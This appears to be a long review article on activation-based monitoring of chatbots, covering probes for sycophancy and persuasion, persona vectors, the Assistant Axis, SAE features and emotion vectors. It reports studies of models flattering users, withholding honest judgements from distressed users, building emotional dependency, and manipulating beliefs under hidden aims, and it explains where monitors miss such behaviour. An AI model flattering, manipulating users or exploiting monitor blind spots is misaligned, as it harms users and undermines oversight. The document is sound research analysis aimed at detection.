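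The paper describes its probes as transferring well to other factual questions, but here too it tested them by steering. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, steering reduced the share of correct answers that Gemma abandoned from 52.0% to 44.4%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the share fell only from 52.4% to 51.5%. Neither result measures how often the 99.6% probe would be right on questions outside TruthfulQA.

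### Does the probe know more than the text?

*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) studies reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In one conversation, a user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks a science question and suggests a wrong answer involving tidal waves. The model starts reasoning correctly, but five sentences in, it mentions the destroyed village and writes that it is leaning towards the user's answer.

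Duszenko looked for sentences like this one by cutting the reasoning off before and after each sentence and having the model finish it 20 times from each point. He called a sentence a sycophantic anchor if including it made the model much less likely to reach the right answer. He then trained probes to identify important sentences from the model's activations, and compared the probes with a simple classifier that used only the words. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%, on sentences that changed the model's accuracy by at least 20 percentage points.

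| Model | Activation probe | Word-based classifier |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

The probe clearly beats a classifier based on word frequencies in one model, roughly ties with it in two and loses to it in the fourth, Falcon. Duszenko suggests that Falcon, which has an unusual architecture, may keep the relevant information outside the residual stream. Even if that is right, an operator running Falcon would do better with the word-frequency classifier, which is itself a much weaker rival than a language model that reads the whole conversation. The two Qwen probes did beat the classifier by 3 to 5 points on the sentences with the strongest effects, so the activations may contain information that the words don't when a model gives in decisively.

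Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, report a far larger gap. They gave Gemma 2 about 950 situations involving social pressure and used system prompts to make it agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. From layer 14 onward, probes distinguished the three kinds of agreement perfectly, while a language model that judged the written replies scored 57.8%.

This comparison does not show that probes work better than judging the text, because the activations depend on the system prompt, which differed between the three conditions, while the judge saw only the replies. Jain and colleagues repeated the test without these prompts, so that only the situation created pressure, and the probes still reached 96.7%. But the situation is also presented as text, so a probe could be recognising that the user is threatening a quarrel rather than detecting why the model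 agreed.

### Persona vectors

Labelled examples are expensive, and a developer might want to monitor a trait, such as possessiveness, for which nobody has collected any. The persona vector method, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids the need for them by having the model act out the trait. As Lambert (2026) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the method starts from a name and a short description, such as "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery". A language model uses these to write pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. The target model answers the same questions under both prompts, and the persona vector is the difference between its mean activations for the two sets of answers.

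*Neural Transparency* (2025) describes how to build the vector for a small Llama model. Claude wrote five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, and Llama produced 400 responses. The researchers kept a response only if its trait rating was above 50 for an encouraging prompt or below 50 for a discouraging one. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each response, rather than using only the last token, and then took the difference between the two groups.

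The method is easy to repeat. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applied it to 53 traits, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to 240. Someone could build a guilt-tripping vector for Jessie without reading any private conversations.

A persona vector for sycophancy captures the difference between a model instructed to flatter and one instructed not to. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested how much of the behaviour depends on this vector. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a sycophantic instruction, but replaced the part of the activation along the vector with its value from a run with the opposite instruction. This accounted for less than a third of the difference in behaviour, so most of what made the model sycophantic was elsewhere in its activations, even in the setting the vector came from. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in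 *Playing Devil's Advocate*, found that steering with vectors for roles such as Skeptic could also reduce sycophancy, although these vectors were nearly at right angles to a direction built specifically for sycophancy, so successful steering doesn't identify a single direction to monitor.

Lambert also writes that the activation at the last token of the prompt, measured along a persona vector, predicts how strongly the model will show the trait in its reply. In a live system, an operator could use this prediction to step in before the user sees the reply. Duszenko's results are much less encouraging, because his probes were only 55% to 68% accurate at the last token of the prompt. Their accuracy rose as the model reasoned.

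The two findings may be compatible. A system prompt that tells a model to flatter largely determines how the model will behave. In Duszenko's conversations, every user pushed for a wrong answer, and whether the model gave in depended on how its reasoning went. An early warning might therefore work for an app whose operator has asked for clinginess, but fail for an ordinary assistant that starts agreeing halfway through a reply.

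### When praise is deserved

The 2025 study of agreement and praise counts all of its exaggerated praise as sycophantic. To make this reasonable, the researchers presented the user as a mathematics professor at Caltech, for whom working out 18 − 12 is too easy to merit being called brilliant. This avoids ambiguous cases, but it also means the researchers didn't test whether the probe can tell deserved praise from undeserved praise. For the short story with sharp dialogue and a muddled ending, the probe might well flag the honest compliment along with the false one.

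The same group took up this problem in a follow-up. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define excess praise as the praise in a reply, $P$, minus the praise that the situation warrants, $W$:

$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\; P - W), \qquad W = \alpha\,\sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta\,(V - E)\big)$$

$V$ is the quality of the user's contribution and $E$ is the quality expected from that person, both between 0 and 1. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ limits how high warranted praise can go, and the remaining symbols are constants fitted to human judgements. The researchers calculate warranted praise separately for the person, their effort and the result, then add the three with weights. Warm praise is fine for a five-year-old who gets a sum right, but Claude's "Great work!" is excessive for an engineer who gets the same sum right, because only the child has done better than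 expected.

On held-out examples, this formula agreed with the researchers' own labels of excessive praise with an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.700 for a GPT-5.4 judge that read the full conversation. This comparison somewhat favors the formula, because its constants came from labels by the same researchers. But two schoolteachers with no training in the framework also labelled replies, and the formula still agreed with their labels better than the judge did, with an AUROC of 0.843 compared with 0.699.

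The comparison with $P$ alone is more informative for probes, because a praise probe roughly measures the amount of praise in the reply. $P$ alone scored 0.851 against the researchers' labels and 0.758 against the teachers'. Detecting praise therefore goes a fair way toward detecting flattery, but a monitor also needs to know how much praise the user deserved. In the study, $V$ came from benchmark scores and $E$ from estimates for invented users, and a live monitor would have neither. The model's activations may contain its own estimate of how good a user's story is, and a probe for that would be very useful, but there is no reason to expect a probe trained on professors and subtraction to find it.

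The follow-up also shows that excessive praise is rarest in the kind of material the probe data came from. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 0.3% of replies about chemistry and 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning. GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of replies about moral reasoning. Claude even praised the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" for its "poetic, contemplative quality."

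People don't fully agree on these cases either. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two teachers agreed with each other at 0.581 and with the researchers at an average of 0.454.

### Comfort, distress and no right answer

Emotional conversations usually have no true answer that a model could abandon, so Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, compared a model's responses to the same post in two settings. They gave seven models posts from Reddit, including 200 in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model first judged the post as somebody else's account, then replied to it as though the user had written it. A model that criticised the stranger but not the user was holding back criticism.

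When the models had judged the writer to be in the wrong, they often withheld that judgement from the user. The rate ranged from 28% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46% for Llama 3.3 70B. Some of this gap between the two conditions may have an innocent explanation, because the researchers explicitly asked for an evaluation only in the first, and people also tend to give fewer verdicts when nobody has asked for one.

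That explanation doesn't account for the effect of emotion, which the researchers measured by comparing replies to the same post in the same format. They added a line to the system prompt about how the user had been feeling lately. Loneliness increased the share of withheld judgements by 12.9 percentage points on average, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Claude changed little when the information came from the system prompt, but its share of withheld judgements rose by 16 points when users themselves said they were distressed. So the users a monitor is most supposed to protect get the least honest replies.

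One case involved a juror who recognised the defendant as an old bully, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. The model called this highly unethical when the juror was a stranger. When the juror was the user, and the system prompt described the user as sad, it wrote, "It's understandable that you might feel a sense of satisfaction", though it never said the juror was right.

The agreement probes have no category for replies that avoid taking a position. Their training data contains models that echo a claim and models that contradict it, but none that change the subject. Yet when users shared unpopular opinions, negative emotions mostly led to this kind of evasion. For opinions that GPT-4o had disagreed with when judging them independently, the share of replies that took no position rose by 58 percentage points when the user was distressed.

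A monitor also cannot treat warmth alone as the warning sign. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) points out that a chatbot can endorse a user's view of events in the same warm language it would use to acknowledge their feelings. For example, "That sounds really painful" acknowledges a feeling, while "you were right to cut her off" endorses a decision, and a reply can contain either without the other.

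Existing measures often confuse undue agreement with warmth. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) found that models trained to be more empathetic became more likely to endorse people who were at fault, but a standard measure of validation didn't rise. For models in the Qwen family, that measure had been counting 73% to 92% of warm replies as validation even when they also told the person they were at fault. Asking people to rate replies might not solve the problem, since *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that chatbots rated as more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic. A probe trained on either kind of label could end up detecting warmth instead of undue agreement.

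Better training data seems feasible. The arithmetic study varied praise and correctness independently, and a version for emotional conversations could do the same with warmth and endorsement. Each user message would get four replies: warm and honest, warm and endorsing, cool and honest, and cool and endorsing. The data would also need some evasive replies. The user's mood would have to be the same across all the replies, or the probe could score well just by detecting sadness.

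The labels could come from the model's judgement of a stranger, as in the study by Li and colleagues, but those judgements vary a lot between models. Claude rated the writer as being in the wrong in 94% of the Reddit conflicts, and Qwen in 58%. These labels would record whether a model had left its judgement out of its reply. Someone would still have to decide whether the judgement was fair, and whether a distressed person needed to hear it just then.

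## Probes for persuasion and persona drift over many turns

A chatbot that withholds a criticism from a distressed user in its first reply may be showing tact, but tact is a less convincing explanation if it is still withholding the criticism three weeks later. A monitor has to track a signal from turn to turn to detect the difference. Researchers have built probes that track persuasion this way, and have found a direction in a model's activations that shows when the model leaves its usual character. Neither measures manipulation itself, so a change in score is not enough to conclude that the chatbot is exploiting someone.

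### Detecting when someone gives in

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes on dialogues in which one speaker tries to talk the other into something. GPT-4o wrote the dialogues, about 100 for each label, and a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, processed them. The main probe takes Llama's activation $h$ from a late layer and computes

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

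where training sets the weights $W$ and offsets $b$, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. One is the probability that the persuader succeeds, and the other is the probability that they fail. Running the probe after every turn shows how these change during the conversation.

The harder of the two tests used PersuasionForGood, a collection of conversations in which one person asks another to donate some of their study payment to the charity Save the Children. These conversations average 20 turns and include small talk and goodbyes, unlike the training dialogues. At each turn, the researchers gave the probe only the conversation so far and calculated how well its scores separated people who donated from people who didn't.

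The AUROC was highest at turns 8, 10 and 12, when people usually said whether they would give. It was lower during the opening small talk and from turn 16 onwards, when most people had already decided. The practical details and goodbyes that followed a decision made the outcome harder to detect.

The pattern was different on DailyPersuasion, a set of dialogues between GPT-based speakers. The AUROC stayed low for most of the conversation and reached 1 on the second-to-last turn, because the simulated listeners tend to object until the end and then agree. An operator who tuned a monitor on simulated conversations could therefore check real ones at the wrong time.

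The probe also scored some polite exchanges incorrectly. In one donation conversation, its score dropped sharply when the listener refused ("I just can't see doing that"), then rose again when the two speakers exchanged a friendly goodbye. A polite phrase such as "Have a nice day!" could therefore trigger a false alarm in a monitor that keeps the highest score from any turn.

Most of the available donation conversations ended in success, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write extra ones that ended in refusal. A probe could therefore score well partly by distinguishing human writing from GPT-4.1's, although that wouldn't explain why it does best at the point where people announce their decision.

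Jaipersaud and colleagues also asked Llama whether the persuader had succeeded. At their best, its answers were almost as accurate as the probe's, and they peaked at roughly the same turns. The probe was faster because asking the question means running the model again at every turn. The only other baseline was GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, so the comparison doesn't show how the probe would do against a strong text monitor.

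Even a perfect probe of this kind would be a poor manipulation monitor, because its score depends on what the listener decides rather than on how the persuader behaves. In one of the donation conversations, the persuader asks, "You can't even donate 0–2 dollars for other kids?" and later claims that one of the children is their own. The listener never gives in, so the correct score is low. In another, the persuader calmly describes the charity and the listener offers a dollar, so the correct score is high.

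### Kinds of appeal and kinds of listener

Another probe from the same study labels appeals as logical, emotional or based on credibility. This is closer to what a monitor needs, because it describes the persuader. But the labels are unreliable, since the agreement score between GPT-4 and a human labeller was only 0.33, where 1 would be perfect.

The researchers therefore compared averages instead of calculating an accuracy. For each turn, they took the average mix of appeals that the probe found across all the conversations and compared it with the average mix that GPT-4.1 nano found. On most turns, the probe came closer to this reference than Llama's own answers did. This is weak evidence, because averages can match when individual judgements don't. For example, if half of the conversations contain an emotional appeal, a detector that flags only the other half will still report the right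 average.

The reference labels also have problems. GPT-4.1 nano found mostly emotional appeals in the first three turns, which are largely greetings. A detector trained on those labels might classify "How are you today?" as emotional pressure.

The study's remaining probes estimate the listener's personality. Neither the probes nor the prompted models consistently came closer to people's self-reported questionnaire scores, which isn't surprising, since a chat about a charity reveals little about whether someone is an introvert. In one conversation, the agreeableness score fell sharply when the listener asked for more information, so a monitor could mistake a careful user for a hostile one.

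Very low agreeableness scores or very high neuroticism scores at turns 3 to 5 identified a large fraction of the people who later refused, but high agreeableness and low neuroticism scores did not reliably identify those who gave. This makes the scores less useful for protecting users, because an operator would most want to know who is easy to influence.

### Does an empathy probe detect real concern?

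Manipulative replies often sound caring, so it would help if activations distinguished genuine concern from an imitation. It's unclear what genuine concern would be in a language model, but researchers could test whether a caring reply serves the user or some other goal.

Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, built empathy probes for three small open models. Empathy here means being willing to set a task aside to help someone, for example by giving up on collecting coins in a game to stop someone harassing another character. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of texts under system prompts that asked for either compassion or efficiency. Cadile used 35 of the pairs to find each model's empathy direction, which is the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of text, and tested it on the other 15.

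At the best layer, the AUROC was between 0.996 and 1.00 in all three models. In one of them, Phi-3, it stayed at 1.00 after Cadile removed 41 words such as "compassion" from the test texts, so the probe wasn't just detecting keywords.

But the test was small and probably easy. It had only 30 texts, from the same five scenarios as the training data, and with so few examples the best of five layers is likely to score well by chance. Cadile also tried 100 random directions in Phi-3. They averaged 0.50, as expected, but about one in twenty scored above 0.857. For random directions to do that well, the two groups of texts must differ in some large and obvious way.

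The probes did much worse when Cadile ran them on 12 replies that Phi-3 had written. Scores from Phi-3's own probe correlated with human ratings of empathy at 0.71, but scores from the probes for Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Llama without safety training barely correlated with those from Phi-3's probe (−0.06 and 0.18). Cadile attributes this to each model representing empathy along a different direction. That would be a good reason not to copy a direction from one model to another, but each probe must have been reading its own model's activations, because the three models' activations have different numbers of dimensions. If all three probes had detected empathy, they should have given similar scores to the same text, whatever their directions. With only 12 replies, chance could explain part of the disagreement.

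The Phi-3 probe gave all 12 replies negative scores, with the empathic ones less negative. Cadile suggests that the probe may measure a lack of task focus rather than empathy. If so, it would be of little use in a companion app, where there is usually no task to focus on.

The study doesn't test imitation. Every empathic text in its data came from a model instructed to be empathic, so in a sense all the empathy was imitated. A better test would use the same comforting reply twice, once after a system prompt to support the user and once after a prompt to maximise their time on the app. If a probe gave both replies the same high score, it would be detecting tone. If it scored them differently, it might be detecting only the system prompt, but that would still be useful if it worked with instructions it hadn't seen in training.

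### How the Assistant Axis works

Language models can play many characters, and companies train them to play a helpful assistant by default. *The Assistant Axis* measures how far a model has moved from that default, a change its researchers call persona drift. They used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers began with 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five system prompts for each role, and the target model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, for a total of 1,200 responses per role. One question was how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work, since an acerbic character and a diplomatic one would answer it differently. A language-model judge then rated whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all in each response. The researchers kept a role if at least ten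 responses showed it, and averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of those responses.

They collected another 1,200 responses from the model behaving normally. The axis is the difference between this default average and the mean of the averages for the fully played roles:

$$a = \bar{x}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{x}_r$$

where $\bar{x}_r$ is the average for role $r$ and $R$ is the number of roles. The projection of a new activation onto $a$ is high when the model resembles its usual self and low when it resembles the average of the other characters.

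There is some evidence that this direction isn't just a product of the subtraction. The researchers also computed the direction along which the roles differ most from each other, without using the default responses. The new direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the axis in each model's middle layer. Roles such as consultant and reviewer were at one end, and characters such as bards and ghosts were at the other.

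A monitor would have to apply the axis to the right tokens. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compared two runs of one long conversation with Qwen, one normal and one with its activations held near the Assistant end of the axis. The runs differed while Qwen was writing but were almost identical while it processed the user's messages. This suggests that the axis describes the user during the user's turns, so averaging over the whole conversation would mix the user's character with the model's.

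Persona measurements also vary by language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) built vectors for the assistant character in many languages. Their average projection was 47 for languages with plenty of training text and 20 for those with little. If an operator set a threshold using English conversations, an ordinary reply in a language with little training text might look like drift.

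### Which conversations cause drift

To see when models drift, the researchers had other language models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns, and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. The target models stayed near the Assistant end in coding and writing but drifted well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This drift occurred with every combination of target model and simulated user.

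The researchers conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just said, and less on where the model was before. They used a small language model to turn each user message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then tried to predict from those numbers where the next reply would fall on the axis. The latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. These results don't fit very well with the word "drift", which suggests that a model moves gradually and does not easily return.

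In one of their examples, a prompt made Qwen play a dealer in insider information, and it then complied with several unethical requests. After the user asked for some ordinary explanations, Qwen's position returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

If a small model can predict most of the position on the axis from one message, a live monitor could get much of the signal without access to the large model's activations. The remaining 23% to 47% might include the information the operator wants, such as whether a reply is unusual for that kind of message. A monitor could isolate this remainder by subtracting the predicted position from the actual one, but the study doesn't test this.

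The messages that caused drift included demands that the model describe its inner experience, requests to write in a particular voice, and emotional disclosures, such as a user saying that their hands had shaken in a pottery class. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the Assistant end. An alarm based on position alone would therefore go off more often for people who confide in the chatbot, whether or not it treats them well.

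Drift doesn't require emotional content either. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found that some changed persona substantially, mostly in their tone and how they described themselves. An exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the usual tone. *The Assistant Axis* found that personas stayed stable in coding conversations, but those lasted at most 15 turns, and the two studies measured drift differently.

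### From drift to manipulation

*The Assistant Axis* tests whether a model far from its default persona is more likely to do harm. The researchers had the models answer a harmless question in each of the 275 roles, recorded their position on the axis, and then asked a harmful question, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. Across 2,750 of these first turns, the correlation between position and the rate of harmful replies was 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model.

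A correlation of that size means that position along the axis accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies. But an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave more of them. Distance along the axis measures how different a character is from the default, which doesn't include most of what makes a character dangerous.

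This experiment also used a different kind of harm, since explaining ransomware to someone who asks for it isn't manipulation, and the models left their default character because a prompt told them to. The evidence linking gradual drift to emotional manipulation comes from a few case studies. In one, a simulated user in distress confided in Qwen, which moved slowly away from the Assistant end. It presented itself as the user's only companion and supported their withdrawal from other people. When the researchers kept Qwen's activations within the normal range, it pointed the user towards other people.

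This is a clear case of dependency-building, and the drift accompanied it. However, a promise to be with someone "forever" is also easy to find in the text. The axis could give an early warning only if the model's position on it fell before the harmful reply, and a handful of illustrative conversations isn't enough to establish how often that happens.

There are also good reasons to expect manipulation without drift. The Assistant end of the axis is close to the consultant role, and a model that gives advice with a hidden aim can still sound like a consultant. Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o hidden aims in ordinary advice chats. When the question was "Should I start investing?", for example, the aim could be to make the user more favourable to high-risk investments. Outside researchers can't place these chats on an axis because GPT-4o's activations aren't public, but practical conversations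 like these kept the open models in their usual character.

A model can manipulate without explicit instructions to do so. In conversations about public policy, Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies when they explicitly steered the model towards using them, and in 8.8% when the steering was not explicit. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common cues, and a model can make them without drifting into another persona.

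A model can also leave the Assistant character when nothing is wrong. For example, a user who asks for a pirate story wants the model to sound like a pirate. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that internal features associated with storytelling and roleplay move a model in the same direction along an axis similar to this one. Telling a story and becoming a different character may therefore be partly the same process inside the model, which would make harmless fiction hard to distinguish from drift.

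Companion apps are even harder to monitor because the operator has chosen the character. Jessie is a role, so her guilt-tripping plea and her plain goodbye might both be far from the Assistant end. The operator could instead measure movement away from Jessie's own average, but if her designers made her needy, pleading would count as normal.

A better test would compare the model's position on the axis with turn-by-turn labels for manipulation. *CoMPASS* (2026) provides one source of such labels. In its conversations, which last at most 12 turns, a language model plays a user who tries to form a parasocial bond, a one-sided emotional attachment, with a chatbot. The benchmark uses the text to score how far the chatbot accepted or resisted the attempt at each turn. Researchers could run an open model through these conversations and check whether its position on the axis predicts the scores,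 and whether it does so earlier than the text does.

Good labels may be difficult to get. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, used language models to rate drift in individual replies. Agreement between the raters was only 0.03 to 0.05, close to chance, and the researchers withdrew the ratings. Simulated users may also distort the results. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in conversations with simulated participants than with real ones, so a detector tested only on simulations would be exposed to manipulation more often than in real use.

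### How much people's beliefs changed

None of these scores measures what happened to the person, but the study by Shen and colleagues measured changes in participants' beliefs. Each of its 1,035 participants picked an everyday question and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. Someone who felt lonely, for example, rated the statement "AI can provide emotional or mental health support". Participants then exchanged 5 to 10 messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

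The researchers randomly gave GPT-4o a harmful hidden aim, a beneficial one or none, each with or without a profile of the participant. The harmful aim roughly doubled people's odds of moving towards the harmful belief, even in short chats on everyday subjects.

Nearly all the existing text-based measures were almost uncorrelated with the size of the change. The exception was a simple rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, which had a still very weak correlation of 0.137. The measures may still be good at finding manipulative language.

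Language models that predicted the new rating from the conversation and the old rating did better, but a correlation doesn't show how large their errors were. The last row of the table is a baseline that ignores the conversation and always predicts no change. Its average error is 15.7 points, which is the average size of the change in ratings.

| Predictor | Correlation with the real change | Average error, in points |
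|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 |
| Always predicting no change | none | 15.7 |

The correlations show that the text contains information about who changed their mind and in which direction. But the predictions are nearly useless for estimating how much a particular person changed. GPT-4o's predictions were only 1.4 points better than assuming no change, and Llama's and Gemini's were slightly worse.

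GPT-4o predicted best, with a correlation of 0.54, when the chatbot had a harmful aim and a profile of the user. All four models did worst when the chatbot had a profile and a beneficial aim (0.18 to 0.34). The researchers suggest that overt pressure makes the effect on people easier to predict. If that's right, a monitor would be less informative when the influence is subtler.

Giving the predictors each participant's age, income, personality scores and moral values made little difference except for DeepSeek, whose correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42. This is another reason to doubt that a monitor would gain much from guessing users' personalities.

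Researchers could repeat the experiment with an open model, save its activations and train a probe on the real changes in belief. The probe would have several times as many training examples as the persuasion probes had, and its outcomes would come from real people. But participants gave their second rating right after a single chat, so the ratings would not show how they behaved later. A lonely person who came away believing that AI can provide emotional support might never use it again, or might slowly stop calling their friends.

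## Sparse autoencoder features and emotion vectors

To train a probe, researchers must decide in advance what to look for and collect labelled examples of it. This is difficult for manipulation, because nobody has a full list of the ways a chatbot might manipulate people. A team collecting guilt trips, for example, would have left out Jessie's "I want to say one more thing". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. Researchers can check which of its features are active when a chatbot does something suspicious, though they still have to work out what each feature means.

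### Training an SAE

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. For each activation $x$, the SAE first computes how active each feature $i$ is:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

Negative values become 0, which switches most features off. The SAE then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by how active the feature is:

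$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on feature activity, scaled by $\lambda$. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to correspond to anything a person could name.

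The penalty also affects which features the SAE learns. Suppose activations have two dimensions, one for pleading and one for goodbyes, and a pleading goodbye has the activation (3, 4). The SAE could rebuild it from a pleading feature with direction (1, 0) at strength 3 and a goodbye feature with direction (0, 1) at strength 4, with a penalty of 7λ. A single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) at strength 5 rebuilds it equally well with a penalty of 5λ. If pleading goodbyes are common in the training text, the SAE may learn a separate feature for them. The general pleading feature could then fail to activate on the replies a monitor is supposed to catch.

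The largest SAE had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any given token. Around 65% of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and the unexplained part, up to 35%, might contain signs of manipulation. The training text contained no conversations in Claude's chat format. The features still responded to chats, but an SAE trained this way has little chance to learn anything specific to how chatbots treat users.

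### A label is a guess about when a feature fires

Researchers can name a feature by reading the passages that activate it, or have a language model do it. *From Syntax to Emotion* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) describes one method in which a model writes a description of the feature and then predicts, from the description alone, where the feature will be active.

Templeton and colleagues checked the labels of four simple features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, by having Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activations of each. Strong activations nearly always matched the label, but weak ones often came from related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks.

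This check measures specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature fires. A monitor also needs sensitivity, meaning the feature fires when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure. A label such as "flattery" is a hypothesis based on the passages where the feature fired, so an operator can infer little from it about how much flattery the feature misses.

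In 2024, the researchers found a feature for sycophantic praise, which activated on lines such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable." When they held it at five times its highest observed value, Claude lavished praise on a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". Sarcastic praise and "me too" expressions of empathy had separate features, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to tell the three apart.

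This is still far from a flattery detector. The published examples are mostly of people grovelling to emperors and other powerful men, which is not much like a chatbot telling a user that their short story is the best in years. The experiment set the feature to five times its normal maximum, so it shows what the feature can do when forced but doesn't measure how strongly it activates during ordinary flattery.

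Another feature, labelled "influence / manipulation", better illustrates the problem. The passages that activated it included a request for tips on staying on your boss's radar and the advice that the way to a man's heart is through his stomach. In these passages, people are talking about influence. A user who wanted to impress their manager might activate the feature, while Jessie's plea might not. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn that knowing about lies is different from telling them.

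### How Anthropic built its emotion vectors

The emotion directions that Sofroniew and colleagues studied in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are not SAE features. The researchers started from a list of 171 emotion words, including "happy", "desperate" and "guilty", and had the model write stories in which a character feels each one. The model wrote 1,200 stories per emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.

They fed the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion $e$ is its average minus the average over all the emotions:

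$$v_e = \bar{x}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{x}_{e'}$$

This is close to the difference-in-means method used for the flattery probes. The vectors' activations sometimes depended on things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers removed from each vector the directions along which emotionally neutral text varies most.

The researchers tested the vectors on a large collection of documents and confirmed that each one activated most strongly on passages with the emotion it represents. They also wrote 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from someone whose dog died that morning, and the matching vectors generally activated.

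*World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. Sofroniew and colleagues had told the model not to use the emotion word or its synonyms in the stories, so that the vectors would capture the emotion rather than the word. But a story about grief still contains words like "funeral" and "tears". The replication used word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context, and averaged them over similar stories. These averages were enough to identify the emotion, including on new topics and with the emotion word banned. The replication used new stories because Anthropic hadn't released the originals, so it tests the method rather than Claude itself.

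A text classifier that needs very little compute might therefore recognise many emotions just as well as a probe. But the averaged word vectors can't explain the results of another test. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which only a number changed, such as the dose of Tylenol a user had taken for back pain. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active. Since the other words stayed the same, the vectors had to reflect what the number meant in context.

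### Whose emotion, and when?

To separate the user's emotion from the emotional tone of the reply, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight user messages that call for a reply in a different mood. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. Emotion vector readings at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with readings just before Claude's reply. A monitor that takes its readings just before the reply would therefore be much less likely to mistake a user's loneliness for manipulation by the chatbot.

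The readings just before the reply also correlated at 0.87 with the average readings over its first 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for the readings at the end of the user's message. This suggests that an operator could estimate the emotional tone of a reply before the user sees any of it. However, the test used only eight messages, and the same vectors produced both sets of readings. The correlation therefore shows that the readings are consistent from one moment to the next, but it doesn't show that a human reader would judge the reply's tone the same way.

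The "loving" vector rose before the reply in all eight cases. In one, the user had been ignoring chest pains for weeks, and Claude answered, "I need to be direct". A high "loving" reading can therefore come just before an honest, concerned reply.

Because the vectors track the emotion relevant to the current phrase, a monitor for dependency-building would have to store the readings and look for a pattern across weeks. The model's later layers carry some context forward, however. For the same description of a big anniversary party, the "happy" reading depended on whether the user had just said things in the marriage were "really hard" or "really good". But a text monitor given the whole message would also have this information.

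### Steering with emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues report that the emotion vectors causally influence how often Claude is sycophantic. According to a summary in the LessWrong forum post *The Geometry of Yes*, positive vectors such as "loving", "happy" and "calm" were associated with sycophancy, and suppressing positive emotion made the model less sycophantic but harsher.

The harshness caused by suppressing the vectors also matters for detection, because it suggests that the vectors represent warmth in general rather than sycophancy specifically. An alarm based on them would therefore go off for warm, honest replies. Text-based measures of validation have the same problem.

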